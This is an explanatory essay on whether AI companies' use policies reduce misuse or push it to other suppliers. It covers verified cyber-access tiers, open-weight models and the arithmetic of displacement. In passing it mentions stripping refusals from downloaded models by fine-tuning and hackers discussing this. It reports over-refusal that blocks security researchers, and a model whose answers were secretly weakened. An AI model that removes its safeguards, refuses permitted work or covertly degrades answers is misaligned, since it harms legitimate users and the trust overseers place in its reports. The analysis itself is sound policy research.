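# Do AI companies' voluntary use restrictions reduce misuse or move it to other suppliers?

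## What use restrictions are and how to count their effect

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish use policies (also called usage, acceptable use or prohibited use policies), which set out what customers may do with their models. A typical policy forbids customers to use the model to write malware, defraud people or make sexual images of children, and lets the company cut off anyone who tries. Each company chooses most of its own rules, and a competitor can choose differently. Customers turned away by one company may therefore go to another, or download a model and run it themselves. People disagree about whether use policies reduce the misuse of AI or mostly change where it happens, partly because they count different things.

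### What the policies forbid

Vendors' policies differ widely on conventional weapons. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban developing, buying or using weapons of any kind. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more detailed and covers, for example, targeting software and mounting weapons on drones. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, dates the current version to November 12, 2026. SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI and the maker of the chatbot Grok, has a much shorter policy that bans biological weapons, chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction but has no clause on conventional weapons. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates violence or terrorism but has no weapons clause. It was still dated December 17, 2024 when ConductAtlas last captured it, in October 2026.

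Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download the model and run it unsupervised. Any rules for using such an open-weight model are in its licence. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* is stricter on paper than most policies for hosted models, since it prohibits military uses and espionage outright. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, applies two sets of rules to its V4 model. Terms of service cover access through its API (the interface by which other software calls a model), and the MIT licence, a short standard text with no limits on use, covers the downloadable weights.

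| Supplier | Conventional weapons | Tracking people | Hacking | Political campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans development, purchase and use | Bans unauthorised monitoring and profiling | Bans breaching others' systems | Bans campaigning and lobbying |
| Anthropic | Bans design, production and testing, including components | Bans tracking without consent, including facial recognition and predictive policing | Bans it without the system owner's authorisation | Bans deceptive forms only |
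| Google | No specific clause | Bans tracking without consent | Bans malware, phishing and disruption of services | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes |
| SpaceXSI | No specific clause | Bans stalking, doxing and espionage | Bans it in a word | No specific clause |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Bans military use and weapon development | Bans collecting private data without a legal right | Bans malicious code | No specific clause; bans disinformation |
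| DeepSeek (V4, downloaded) | No limits | No limits | No limits | No limits |

All developers with a use policy prohibit hacking, but they differ on political campaigning, and at least one has changed its rules. Stanford researcher Kevin Klyman reviewed policies from 2024 in his post *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* and listed Anthropic and OpenAI among the developers that explicitly prohibited campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic's current policy prohibits fake personas, hidden sponsorship and automated calls that conceal their artificial origin, but does not prohibit an honest campaign leaflet.

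The leaflet is a reason to define "misuse" carefully. From here on, it means use that harms third parties and that a restrictive vendor's policy forbids. A restrictive vendor forbids and blocks the use in question, while a permissive vendor allows it or doesn't enforce its ban. The same company can be restrictive about malware and permissive about rifles. Campaign leaflets and targeting software for a country's own army are disputed uses, which are lawful but controversial. A disputed use moving to another supplier is not obviously bad, whereas a phishing operation doing so is.

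*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) is the fullest survey of these policies, though it is now dated. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which released their main model's weights, and coded every line. He found 127 distinct restrictions. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 of the 30 policies, but weapons and surveillance each appeared in only seven. Anthropic's policy named 69 prohibited uses, and that of Writer, a startup, named 14. These counts don't measure how much misuse a vendor stops. Google's policy had no weapons clause, for example, but a reader can infer little from that about what Google's models will do when someone asks for help with a bomb.

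### The layers of enforcement

Contract comes first. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) form a contract that includes the use policy, and OpenAI's *Business Terms* incorporate OpenAI's policies in the same way. A customer who breaks the rules is then in breach, which gives the vendor grounds to end the service. (Whether a court would enforce the terms beyond that is another matter.)

Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that scan requests or answers and block some of them. Klyman calls the rules behind these refusals and blocks a model behaviour policy, because they govern the model, whereas a use policy governs the user. The two policies don't match exactly. Anthropic warns that a blocked user hasn't necessarily violated anything, and many violations presumably go unblocked. A model may, for example, write the same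 polite payment reminder for an honest bookkeeper and a fraudster.

Monitoring can catch some misuse that refusals miss, because it looks at behaviour over many requests. Google's help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, describes a mix of automated detection and human review. Detected violations can lead to increasingly severe account sanctions. Anthropic may warn a user or slow down, limit, suspend or close the account, and it forbids banned users to return through another account. Google sends notices first and may restrict access to the product, or to the whole Google account, after repeated violations. Both OpenAI and Google let users appeal.

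A vendor can enforce an account ban only to the extent that it knows who holds each account. If opening a new account takes only a new email address, a ban delays the misuser by only a few minutes. Partly for this reason, vendors have started to add identity checks. Under Anthropic terms dated July 8, 2026, the company may ask consumers to confirm their age or identity in certain circumstances, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that this can involve a scan of a government document or a photo or video of the user. These terms do not cover business customers or the API.

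Most of this needs a vendor that sits between the user and the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, nobody monitors the requests and there is no account to close. Meta's Llama 4 policy gives an email address for reporting violations. The licence and any refusals the developer trained in remain, but users can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on their own examples. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for governing models at the point of use and found that fifteen already rest on technology in commercial production. That finding applies to a cooperative host facing users of low to medium skill. Fine-tuning removes controls inside the model, but controls on the surrounding platform can survive it, so it matters where an open-weight model runs. The larger version of DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, so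 most people who want it will have to rent machines from a company that could set its own rules. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, a model card from August 2026, describes a model that fits on a single consumer graphics card and needs no network connection. Meta recommends that whoever deploys it add guardrails, but its licence, Apache 2.0, has no list of forbidden uses. Meta still maintains the older Llama licence, and ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows the company updating web addresses in it that same month.

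Outsiders have rarely been able to tell how much effort a vendor puts into any of these layers. Klyman reports that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

### Why the policies are voluntary

Much of the conduct that use policies forbid is already a crime. Vendors voluntarily police it and forbid some lawful conduct as well. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their use policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on the models. Klyman points out that the Act does not require providers to enforce those policies or restrict any particular use, and neither did the commitments that AI companies made to the White House. China's 2023 rules go further, requiring providers of generative AI services to act against illegal use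 with warnings, limits and suspensions. Chinese guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must address, including subversion of state power.

Elsewhere a vendor can rewrite its policy when it likes. OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries since February 2021. Early on, the company reviewed developers' applications one by one and expressly disallowed tweet generators. In November 2022 it dropped the requirement to register applications and switched to monitoring. Vendors can also make exceptions. OpenAI grants them case by case to approved partners, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with government customers. In 2024 Klyman saw a problem with such private arrangements, because the vendor and its client know what the client is doing with the model, while the public can see only the published policy.

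### Three kinds of customer

Honest customers don't want to do anything the policy forbids. A ban on malware hinders a law firm only when the model refuses a harmless request by mistake. Klyman thinks policies have some effect on this group even without enforcement, since most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule simply because it exists.

Risky customers intend misuse, or would take it up if it were easy. They are the people the policy is for.

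Use restrictions are hard to apply to legitimate customers whose work looks risky. A security tester probing a client's network sends much the same requests as an attacker, and a vaccine researcher asks about the same viruses as someone planning to use them as weapons, so the vendor has to guess the purpose of a request. Anthropic's policy exempts security work that a system's owner has authorised, and the company runs verification programmes through which customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for looser safeguards. Meta invites researchers and government agencies whose projects fall under a Llama prohibition to request permission, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. People who test AI models for dangerous flaws have found it harder to get exemptions. Klyman cites a review of seven major developers, none of which gave researchers a comprehensive exemption, and more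 than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for one. OpenAI's current policy still forbids "unsolicited safety testing".

When a vendor tightens its rules and traffic shifts to a permissive competitor, some of that traffic comes from security testers who got tired of refusals. Counting all of it as displaced misuse would overstate how much misuse moved.

### Who buys from whom, and how much misuse there is

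Suppose a vendor bans phishing and enforces the ban so well that every scammer among its customers leaves for a permissive competitor. Honest and risky customers now use different vendors, an outcome called separation. The restrictive vendor can truthfully advertise that its customer base is clean, but the total number of phishing emails may be the same as before. Phishing can also fall without separation, if the scammers keep their accounts, find the model useless for phishing, and don't bother to set up another model.

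Who buys from whom is a separate question from aggregate misuse, which is the harm done through all suppliers together. A vendor's count of closed accounts covers only its own customers. The vendor can't work out total misuse from that count because it doesn't see where banned users go.

Some arithmetic helps. Let *m* be the harm from misuse at the vendor before it adopts the policy, and *b* the share of it that the policy stops. Of the misuse stopped, a share *s* continues through another supplier; this is displacement. Let *h* be the harm the displaced misuse does there, relative to the harm it would have done at the original vendor, so that *h* = 1 means no difference. The policy stops *m* × *b*. Misuse worth *m* × *b* × *s* turns up elsewhere and does *m* × *b* × *s* × *h* of harm. Subtracting gives the net reduction:

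**net reduction = m × b × (1 − s × h)**

In an invented example, *m* = 100 and *b* = 0.6, so the policy stops 60 units of harm. If 70% of that harm moves (*s* = 0.7) to a supplier whose weaker model does half the damage (*h* = 0.5), 42 units move and shrink to 21, for a net reduction of 39. If instead 90% moves and does 20% more damage than before (*s* = 0.9, *h* = 1.2), 54 units move and grow to 64.8, so aggregate misuse rises by 4.8. The vendor's own records would show 60 units stopped in both cases.

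Whether a policy helps or hurts depends only on *s* × *h*. Stricter enforcement raises *b*, which makes the gain or loss proportionally larger. With *b* at 0.9, the gain of 39 becomes 58.5 and the loss of 4.8 becomes 7.2. Since *s* can't be larger than 1, a policy can increase aggregate misuse only if *h* is above 1. With 90% displacement, *h* has to exceed about 1.11.

The same misuse could do more harm after moving to another supplier, most likely because oversight is lost. A vendor that monitors its accounts can interrupt an operation halfway or pass evidence to the authorities, as OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all commit to doing with child sexual abuse material. It can't see what a misuser does with a downloaded model. This loss counts only if the vendor was monitoring before the policy, or would have been without it. The volume of misuse could also grow, because someone who has set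 up a private model no longer faces rate limits or refusals and may run ten scams where there used to be one. The permissive supplier may also have a better model for the job. A weaker model would lower *h*, and how much weaker the alternatives are is an empirical question.

The formula uses shares of harm, but most available data count people. If nine in ten scammers give up when a vendor bans them, *s* appears to be 0.1, but it could be 0.8 if the tenth ran the largest operation and continues elsewhere. The formula also omits the burden on legitimate users such as security testers and vaccine researchers, whom *m* does not include, so a policy with a positive net reduction may still not be worthwhile.

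## The case that restrictions sort honest customers from risky ones

The most favourable account of use restrictions is that they lead customers to sort themselves. A ban on malware hardly affects an honest customer, but it makes the product much less useful to someone who wants to write malware, so that person has a reason to leave. The restrictive vendor keeps its honest customers and can concentrate its monitoring on the few doubtful customers who remain. It can also offer its strongest models to people it has checked, while misusers have to settle for whatever permissive vendors sell. This reasoning comes from two economic models of the 1970s, one about job applicants and one about insurance.

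### Signalling and screening

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed how a qualification could raise people's pay even if earning it taught them nothing useful. In his simplest example, some workers produce 1 unit of value for an employer and others produce 2, and workers know which kind they are but employers can't tell. Education doesn't raise anyone's output, but a course of length *y* takes *y* units of effort for the less productive workers and only *y*/2 for the more productive ones.

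Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who has finished the course, whose length is *y*, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker nets 2 − *y* by taking the course and 1 by skipping it, so they skip it if *y* is more than 1. A productive worker nets 2 − *y*/2 by taking it, so they take it if *y* is less than 2. If the course length is between 1 and 2, only productive workers enrol. Employers find that graduates are more productive, which gives them no reason to change what they pay. This is called signalling, in which people who know their own type reveal it by doing something the other type would not find worthwhile.

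Sorting may make no one better off. With *y* at 1.5, a productive worker keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, and a less productive one gets 1. If half the workers were productive and there were no course, competing employers would pay everyone the average, 1.5. Sorting therefore leaves both kinds of worker worse off in this example, without changing total output.

Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz studied a similar problem in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976), but let the uninformed side move first. In an invented example of their idea, suppose every driver would lose 1,000 in a crash, and careful drivers have a 10% chance of crashing while reckless drivers have a 30% chance. To break even on full cover, an insurer would charge careful drivers 100 and reckless drivers 300, but it can't tell them apart, and everyone would claim to be careful. It therefore offers one policy that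 costs 300 and covers the whole loss, and another that costs 20 and pays out only 200.

A careful driver prefers the small policy, which is fairly priced for them. A reckless driver would make money on it on average, since a 30% chance of a 200 payout is worth 60, but would also have a 30% chance of losing the other 800. If reckless drivers dislike that risk enough, they pay 300 for full cover, and the insurer can tell the two types apart by what they buy. This is called screening, in which an uninformed party offers terms that lead customers to reveal their type by what they choose.

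Both models depend on one option being harder on one group than on the other. Studying is harder for less productive workers, and going without cover is riskier for reckless drivers, who crash more often. Likewise, a use restriction sorts customers only if it burdens risky customers more than honest ones. A well-enforced ban on malware easily meets this condition. A crude filter that blocks every message containing the word "exploit" may not, because attackers can learn to avoid the word while security staff keep using it.

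Sorting leaves honest people worse off in both models. Productive workers sit through a useless course, and careful drivers go without full cover they would buy at a fair price. The comparison with insurance is imperfect because an AI vendor has weaker reasons to screen. An insurer pays the reckless drivers' claims, whereas the victims of a phishing campaign bear most of the losses. The vendor screens mainly to protect its reputation and limit its legal exposure.

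### Customers choosing between two vendors

Suppose a restrictive vendor's model would be worth 100 to any customer if it never refused anything, and a permissive vendor's model is worth 90. The restriction lowers the first model's value to an honest customer by 3, through the occasional mistaken refusal, so the honest customer still gets 97 and stays. It lowers the value to a risky customer by 40, leaving 60, so the risky customer switches to the permissive vendor. A customer stays if their loss from the restriction is smaller than the restrictive vendor's initial lead, which is 10 here, so the restriction separates the two groups when that lead is larger than the honest customer's loss and smaller than the risky customer's.

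Now suppose the permissive model is worth only 50. The restrictive model's lead grows to 50, which is more than any customer loses from the restriction. The risky customer gets 60 from the restrictive vendor and 50 from the permissive one, so they stay and use the model for ordinary work, and the vendor blocks their malware requests.

Misuse falls in this second market but may not fall in the first. When the permissive model was worth 90, all the misuse moved to it, so the displaced share *s* was 1. A model that is 10% less valuable overall can be just as good at writing phishing emails. If it is, the relative harm of displaced misuse, *h*, is also 1, and the net reduction is zero. When the permissive model was worth 50, no misuse moved, so everything the vendor blocked was a real reduction. Restrictions can therefore separate honest customers from risky ones perfectly without reducing misuse.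 A vendor that blocks thousands of attempts a week may prevent more misuse than one whose customers never attempt any.

A restrictive vendor can also widen its lead by improving its own model. If that model were worth 150 and the permissive one still 90, risky customers would again stay and have their requests blocked. But any who got around the restrictions would be misusing a much better model.

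The example assumes that each customer uses only one vendor, which makes the restriction look more effective than it would be. A scammer can keep a restricted account for ordinary work and download a permissive model for the scams, so the misuse moves to another supplier even though the first vendor keeps the customer. The restriction stops the scams altogether only if the permissive model is too weak or too much trouble to use for them.

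### Losing the security researchers

The restriction hinders security researchers more than other honest customers, because they often need an exploit (working code that takes advantage of a software flaw) to prove that the flaw matters. Suppose it lowers the value they get from the restrictive vendor by 15, to 85. They get 90 from the permissive vendor, so they leave along with the misusers.

| Customer | Cost of restriction | Value of restrictive vendor | Choice if permissive model is worth 90 | Choice if it is worth 50 |
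|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 3 | 97 | Restrictive | Restrictive |
| Risky customer | 40 | 60 | Permissive | Restrictive, misuse blocked |
| Security researcher | 15 | 85 | Permissive | Restrictive |
| Researcher with verified access | 5 | 95 | Restrictive | Restrictive |

If the permissive model is worth only 50, the researchers stay and put up with the refusals. The vendor then loses no revenue and has less reason to fix the problem, although the researchers get less done.

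According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", and the company is still trying to reduce mistaken blocks on secure coding. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models last summer.

Restrictions can also drive away honest customers when they are unpredictable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, limited work on competing language models as well as hacking and bioweapons. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) complained that the company at first secretly weakened the model's answers for users it detected doing such research. Customers who can't tell whether a bad answer was deliberately weakened have to trust all the answers less. After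 a backlash, Anthropic agreed to tell users when it weakened answers, but kept the limits. Ng writes that sudden rule changes like this made developers doubt whether they should build on any single vendor's model.

Vendors' main response to over-refusal is verified access, a tier with fewer restrictions for customers who prove who they are and what work they do. Suppose it reduces the researchers' loss from 15 to 5, with the remaining 5 due to paperwork and the refusals that still occur. They now get 95 from the restrictive vendor, so they return to it.

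The tier has to be expensive for misusers to enter, though. If a criminal could get in with forged documents at a total cost of 8, the restrictive vendor's model would still be worth 92 to them, and they would have the better model with fewer restrictions. Misuse would probably be worse than if the tier didn't exist. If the vendor's model has a lead of 10, getting past the checks must cost a misuser more than 10 and a researcher less than 10.

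### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its verified tier on February 5, 2026. It conceded in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions had "historically created friction for good-faith work". Individuals could verify their identity automatically, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models.

In April OpenAI added more tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse security work less often. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to "thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams". Those numbers were planned, and OpenAI didn't state how many defenders or teams it had already admitted.

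In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed what each access level changed, using a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw, but it wrote one for a verified user. It refused when that user then asked to run the exploit against a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, built the attack. OpenAI had trained that version mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to be much more capable. Verified users still could not get help with stealing passwords or deploying malware.

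In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and Daybreak Red for finding and testing exploits. The company measured how often its models carried out requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the models carried out 1.5% of these requests for ordinary users of GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.0% for Blue users, and 95.0% for Red users with the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. The previous cyber model had carried out 57.3%, and security researchers had complained of persistent refusals.

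For these advanced requests, passing the checks for Blue made almost no difference. OpenAI's test didn't cover the everyday defensive tasks that Blue is meant for, where removing the outer filters may help a lot. But the restriction would hinder a professional exploit writer about as much in Blue as outside it.

Many such people can't get into Red. By late November 2026 OpenAI accepted only organisations into that tier, with a few exceptions for individuals. Blue access didn't reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest general model, so an independent researcher in that tier had to use an older model or accept the standard safeguards. In the example's terms, verification had lowered the cost to 5 for a security firm but left it near 15 for many freelancers.

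OpenAI reviews each applicant's identity, intended work and ability to strengthen security more widely. A contract or purchase doesn't guarantee admission, which makes sense as screening because a criminal group with money could outbid many honest researchers. The company also forbids approved users from reselling their access or building it into products for their own customers, although a separate partner programme allows some of this.

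OpenAI has since added another check. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that GPT-6 Cyber, announced on November 5, went first to a select group of Red customers and that the rest would get it over the following weeks.

### Anthropic's narrower release

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In early April 2026, it gave the members of Project Glasswing access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic named Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners and extended access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The general public could not use the model.

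OpenAI presented its own programme as more open. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. But OpenAI at first limited its most permissive model to vetted organisations and researchers. Both companies were choosing who could use their most dangerous tools, though OpenAI planned to give access to many more people.

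Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the company was adding about 150 organisations to its roughly 50 initial partners. Anthropic then released two versions of its next model. Poireault's *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* (2026) reports that vetted partners could get Mythos 5, while anyone could buy Fable 5, which had guardrails. The two versions resemble the insurer's two policies, except that Anthropic decides who may have the less restricted one.

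On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program and created three tiers. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for software developers, lists them as Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Higher tiers have fewer blocks and stricter checks. Individual researchers can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as responding to break-ins, but only organisations can get Red Team Access, which covers simulated attacks. All three tiers include Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic has moved some way towards OpenAI's approach. Shao reports that Google has a similar programme, Fairwind, which lets vetted defenders use its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

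### Whether the checks keep misusers out

Most of these checks should be harder on misusers than on researchers. Giving a real name or signing a statement that the work is lawful makes a criminal easier to prosecute but does little harm to an honest applicant. Monitoring works similarly. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit customers who want it to keep no record of their requests, or who use its models through other companies' platforms, because it sees less of what they do.

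A thief who takes over a verified account skips the application, which is partly why the companies have tightened their sign-in rules. Since September 1, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key, a small device. Anthropic's Defense Access users have until December 15 to adopt a sign-in method that resists phishing and to stop using API keys, according to the *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* summary.

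Monitoring burdens honest researchers more than it first appears to, because their sessions can contain a client's unpatched flaws or methods that they sell. In late October OpenAI told Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, including safeguards against misuse, even if the members had opted out of sharing. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) describes angry reactions from users who feared that OpenAI would train competitors to their businesses. Matin replied that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Anthropic makes data retention a condition of joining its programme. Researchers who object to these terms may, like misusers, prefer a downloaded model that nobody monitors.

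It is hard to judge how well the checks work. OpenAI's announcements from February to August don't include the number of applicants, rejections, or approved users later removed for misuse. Anthropic has published the number of its partners and the number of flaws they found. Neither company appears to have published figures on abuse within its tiers. The programmes clearly make some legitimate work easier, but outsiders still mostly have to trust the vendors that they don't also help misusers.

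### A head start for defenders

Honest customers' work strengthens the argument for sorting. If defenders get the best models first and fix flaws before attackers find them, attackers who have moved to a permissive vendor have fewer ways in. Displaced misuse then does less harm, which lowers *h*, so the policy can reduce aggregate misuse even if every attacker switches suppliers.

Some evidence supports the first step. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Shao reports that 588 of the Linux flaws were previously unknown. According to Johnson, OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's owners, who patched them.

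These are counts of flaws, and nobody knows how many attacks the fixes prevented. Axios notes that some security experts consider many AI-found vulnerabilities neither new nor easy to exploit. A patch also protects only those who install it, and small organisations are often slow to do so. OpenAI is trying to reach some of them through a $1 billion programme of subsidised access, training and support, announced in September in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The head start matters most while permissive models are well behind, because once attackers can find the same flaws with a downloaded model, a defender still waiting for approval has no advantage.

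### Why lost revenue makes a restriction credible

Buyers and regulators face a different information problem, because a vendor knows how seriously it enforces its policy and they don't. A vendor can publish a ban at almost no expense even if it never intends to enforce it, much as a careless website can display a trust seal. By Spence's logic, a restriction is a credible signal only if a careless vendor would lose too much by imitating it, most obviously in revenue.

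Suppose buyers' trust is worth 20 to any vendor that visibly turns away risky customers. A careless vendor loses 30 in profit by doing so. A careful vendor loses only 10, because it would have spent most of that money investigating those customers. The careful vendor comes out 10 ahead by turning them away and the careless one would end up 10 behind, so only the careful vendor does it. If trust were worth 40, both would turn risky customers away. This would help reduce misuse, but buyers could no longer tell which vendor was careful.

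Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but outsiders can't easily tell how many. The restriction may also have brought in business. According to Ng, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's approach "incredible marketing" and compared it to announcing a bomb and then selling the bomb shelter. Models like this also take a lot of computing power to run, so a company short of chips might have had to ration access anyway. The ban on using Fable 5 to build competing models is even weaker evidence of good intentions, because it could protect Anthropic's revenue.

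Governments now prompt some restrictions, and buyers can learn little about a vendor's own standards from limits it didn't choose. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to partners approved by the Trump administration, at the administration's request, and said that this should not become the long-term default. Earlier that month Anthropic had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to the update history on the page for its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

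A vendor that loses an identifiable customer because it refuses to relax a restriction, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, gives stronger evidence that it means what it publishes. The use may still continue, because the customer can buy from another supplier.

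## The case that restrictions only move risky customers to other suppliers

A customer who loses access to one AI model can often get another, so some people conclude that use restrictions hardly reduce misuse. *Model Panic*, an essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, questions whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or "only controls who can use it easily". It argues that each time American models become harder to get or less reliable, users are "merely redirected to other options".

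R Street was writing mostly about government policy and limited releases such as Project Glasswing, but the reasoning applies equally to use policies. It depends on four premises. Misusers don't care whose model does the task. Switching takes them little effort or money. One permissive supplier can serve everyone the other vendors turn away. The restrictive vendor can't see what misusers do after they leave.

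If the first three premises are true, restrictions don't reduce misuse overall. Showing that restrictions are harmful, and not just useless, also requires the premise about lost oversight or some other reason why misuse does more damage after it moves.

R Street's main example is GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.AI) released in June 2026, a day after the US government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Within weeks, hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to remove its safety controls. But many of the redirected users R Street has in mind are developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi who want a product that won't disappear. American vendors lose business when these developers switch, but the switch doesn't move any misuse.

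### Whether any model will do

Many models are good enough for some kinds of misuse, such as writing scam emails. For finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software, the best model may succeed where the next best fails. The premise that other suppliers offer an adequate substitute therefore holds only for some tasks, depending on how far permissive models lag behind at each.

Some rule-breakers also want a particular vendor's model. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had harvested more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Stout 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). Laboratories do this partly for distillation, training their own model on another model's answers. They try to get around a ban rather than switch to a permissive vendor, because that vendor's model isn't the one they want to copy.

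Distillation mainly harms the vendor, so it isn't misuse in the sense used here, but it can lead to misuse. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said one of the three laboratories, Moonshot AI, had built its open-weight model Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, a restrictive vendor's weak enforcement helped create a model that anyone can run without supervision.

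### What switching costs

Running a large open-weight model privately is harder than moving to another company's chatbot, which takes a few minutes. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Z.AI and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that the largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. They therefore expect the risk from these models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

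Misusers can share the work, though. The first to switch may need weeks and a skilled engineer to strip the refusals from a model, but they can then upload the modified version. After that, others need only a copy and a machine that can run it.

### Whether one permissive supplier is enough

Unlike a shop that keeps selling something its competitors have dropped, a developer that publishes a model's weights can't run out of stock, because copies cost almost nothing. If one such model is good enough for a given misuse and easy enough to run, restrictions by ten other vendors prevent no more of that misuse than restrictions by one.

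A developer can't take back copies of a model that people have already downloaded. R Street reports that Beijing appears to be considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such limits wouldn't affect existing copies, but they would cut off better free models from China. A permissive vendor that hosts its model is more vulnerable, since it needs chips and a way to take payment, and a government can put pressure on it.

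Restrictions may also encourage new suppliers. Stout cites research by Ernest Liu and three co-authors on a 2007 American rule that limited exports to China. The rule reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers spent more on research and filed more patents in the restricted technologies. The parallel is loose because a scammer who loses an account won't train a model, though a company might if it notices many dissatisfied customers.

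### Losing sight of misusers

Stout argues that companies that host models may be able to prevent misuse more cheaply than anyone else, because they see how people open accounts, how they pay and what patterns their requests follow. Hosts can no longer collect this evidence when a scammer moves from a monitored service to a private computer, but they can if the scammer moves to another monitored service, where the new host can see the activity and the two companies can share information.

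The premise is also a stronger argument against closing accounts than against refusing requests. A misuser whose requests are refused may keep rephrasing them for days, and the vendor can study those attempts. Closing the account ends them, at least until the person opens another.

### Marginal risk

Companies and researchers often make a more general version of this argument in terms of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. A new model that could help someone make a toxin has a high absolute risk, but its marginal risk may be low if people can already download other models that are just as helpful. Similarly, a safeguard's marginal benefit is the net reduction in harm after accounting for what misusers can get elsewhere.

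The answer depends on what the new model is compared with. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for severe risks, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. That baseline is fixed, so OpenAI can't declare a model harmless just because competitors have released similar ones. But when the company's internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other developers' models, a baseline that rises with every dangerous release.

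Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a fixed baseline, such as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, to assess the risk of novel chemical and biological weapons. The company considers whether its model can replace scarce experts whom a weapons team would need in that world.

### What companies may do when a competitor is less careful

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules about competitors into their policies, but these rules cover catastrophes, not everyday fraud. OpenAI defines severe harm as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

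OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a system there with High or Critical capability (OpenAI's two danger levels) and no comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause a day after OpenAI published it.

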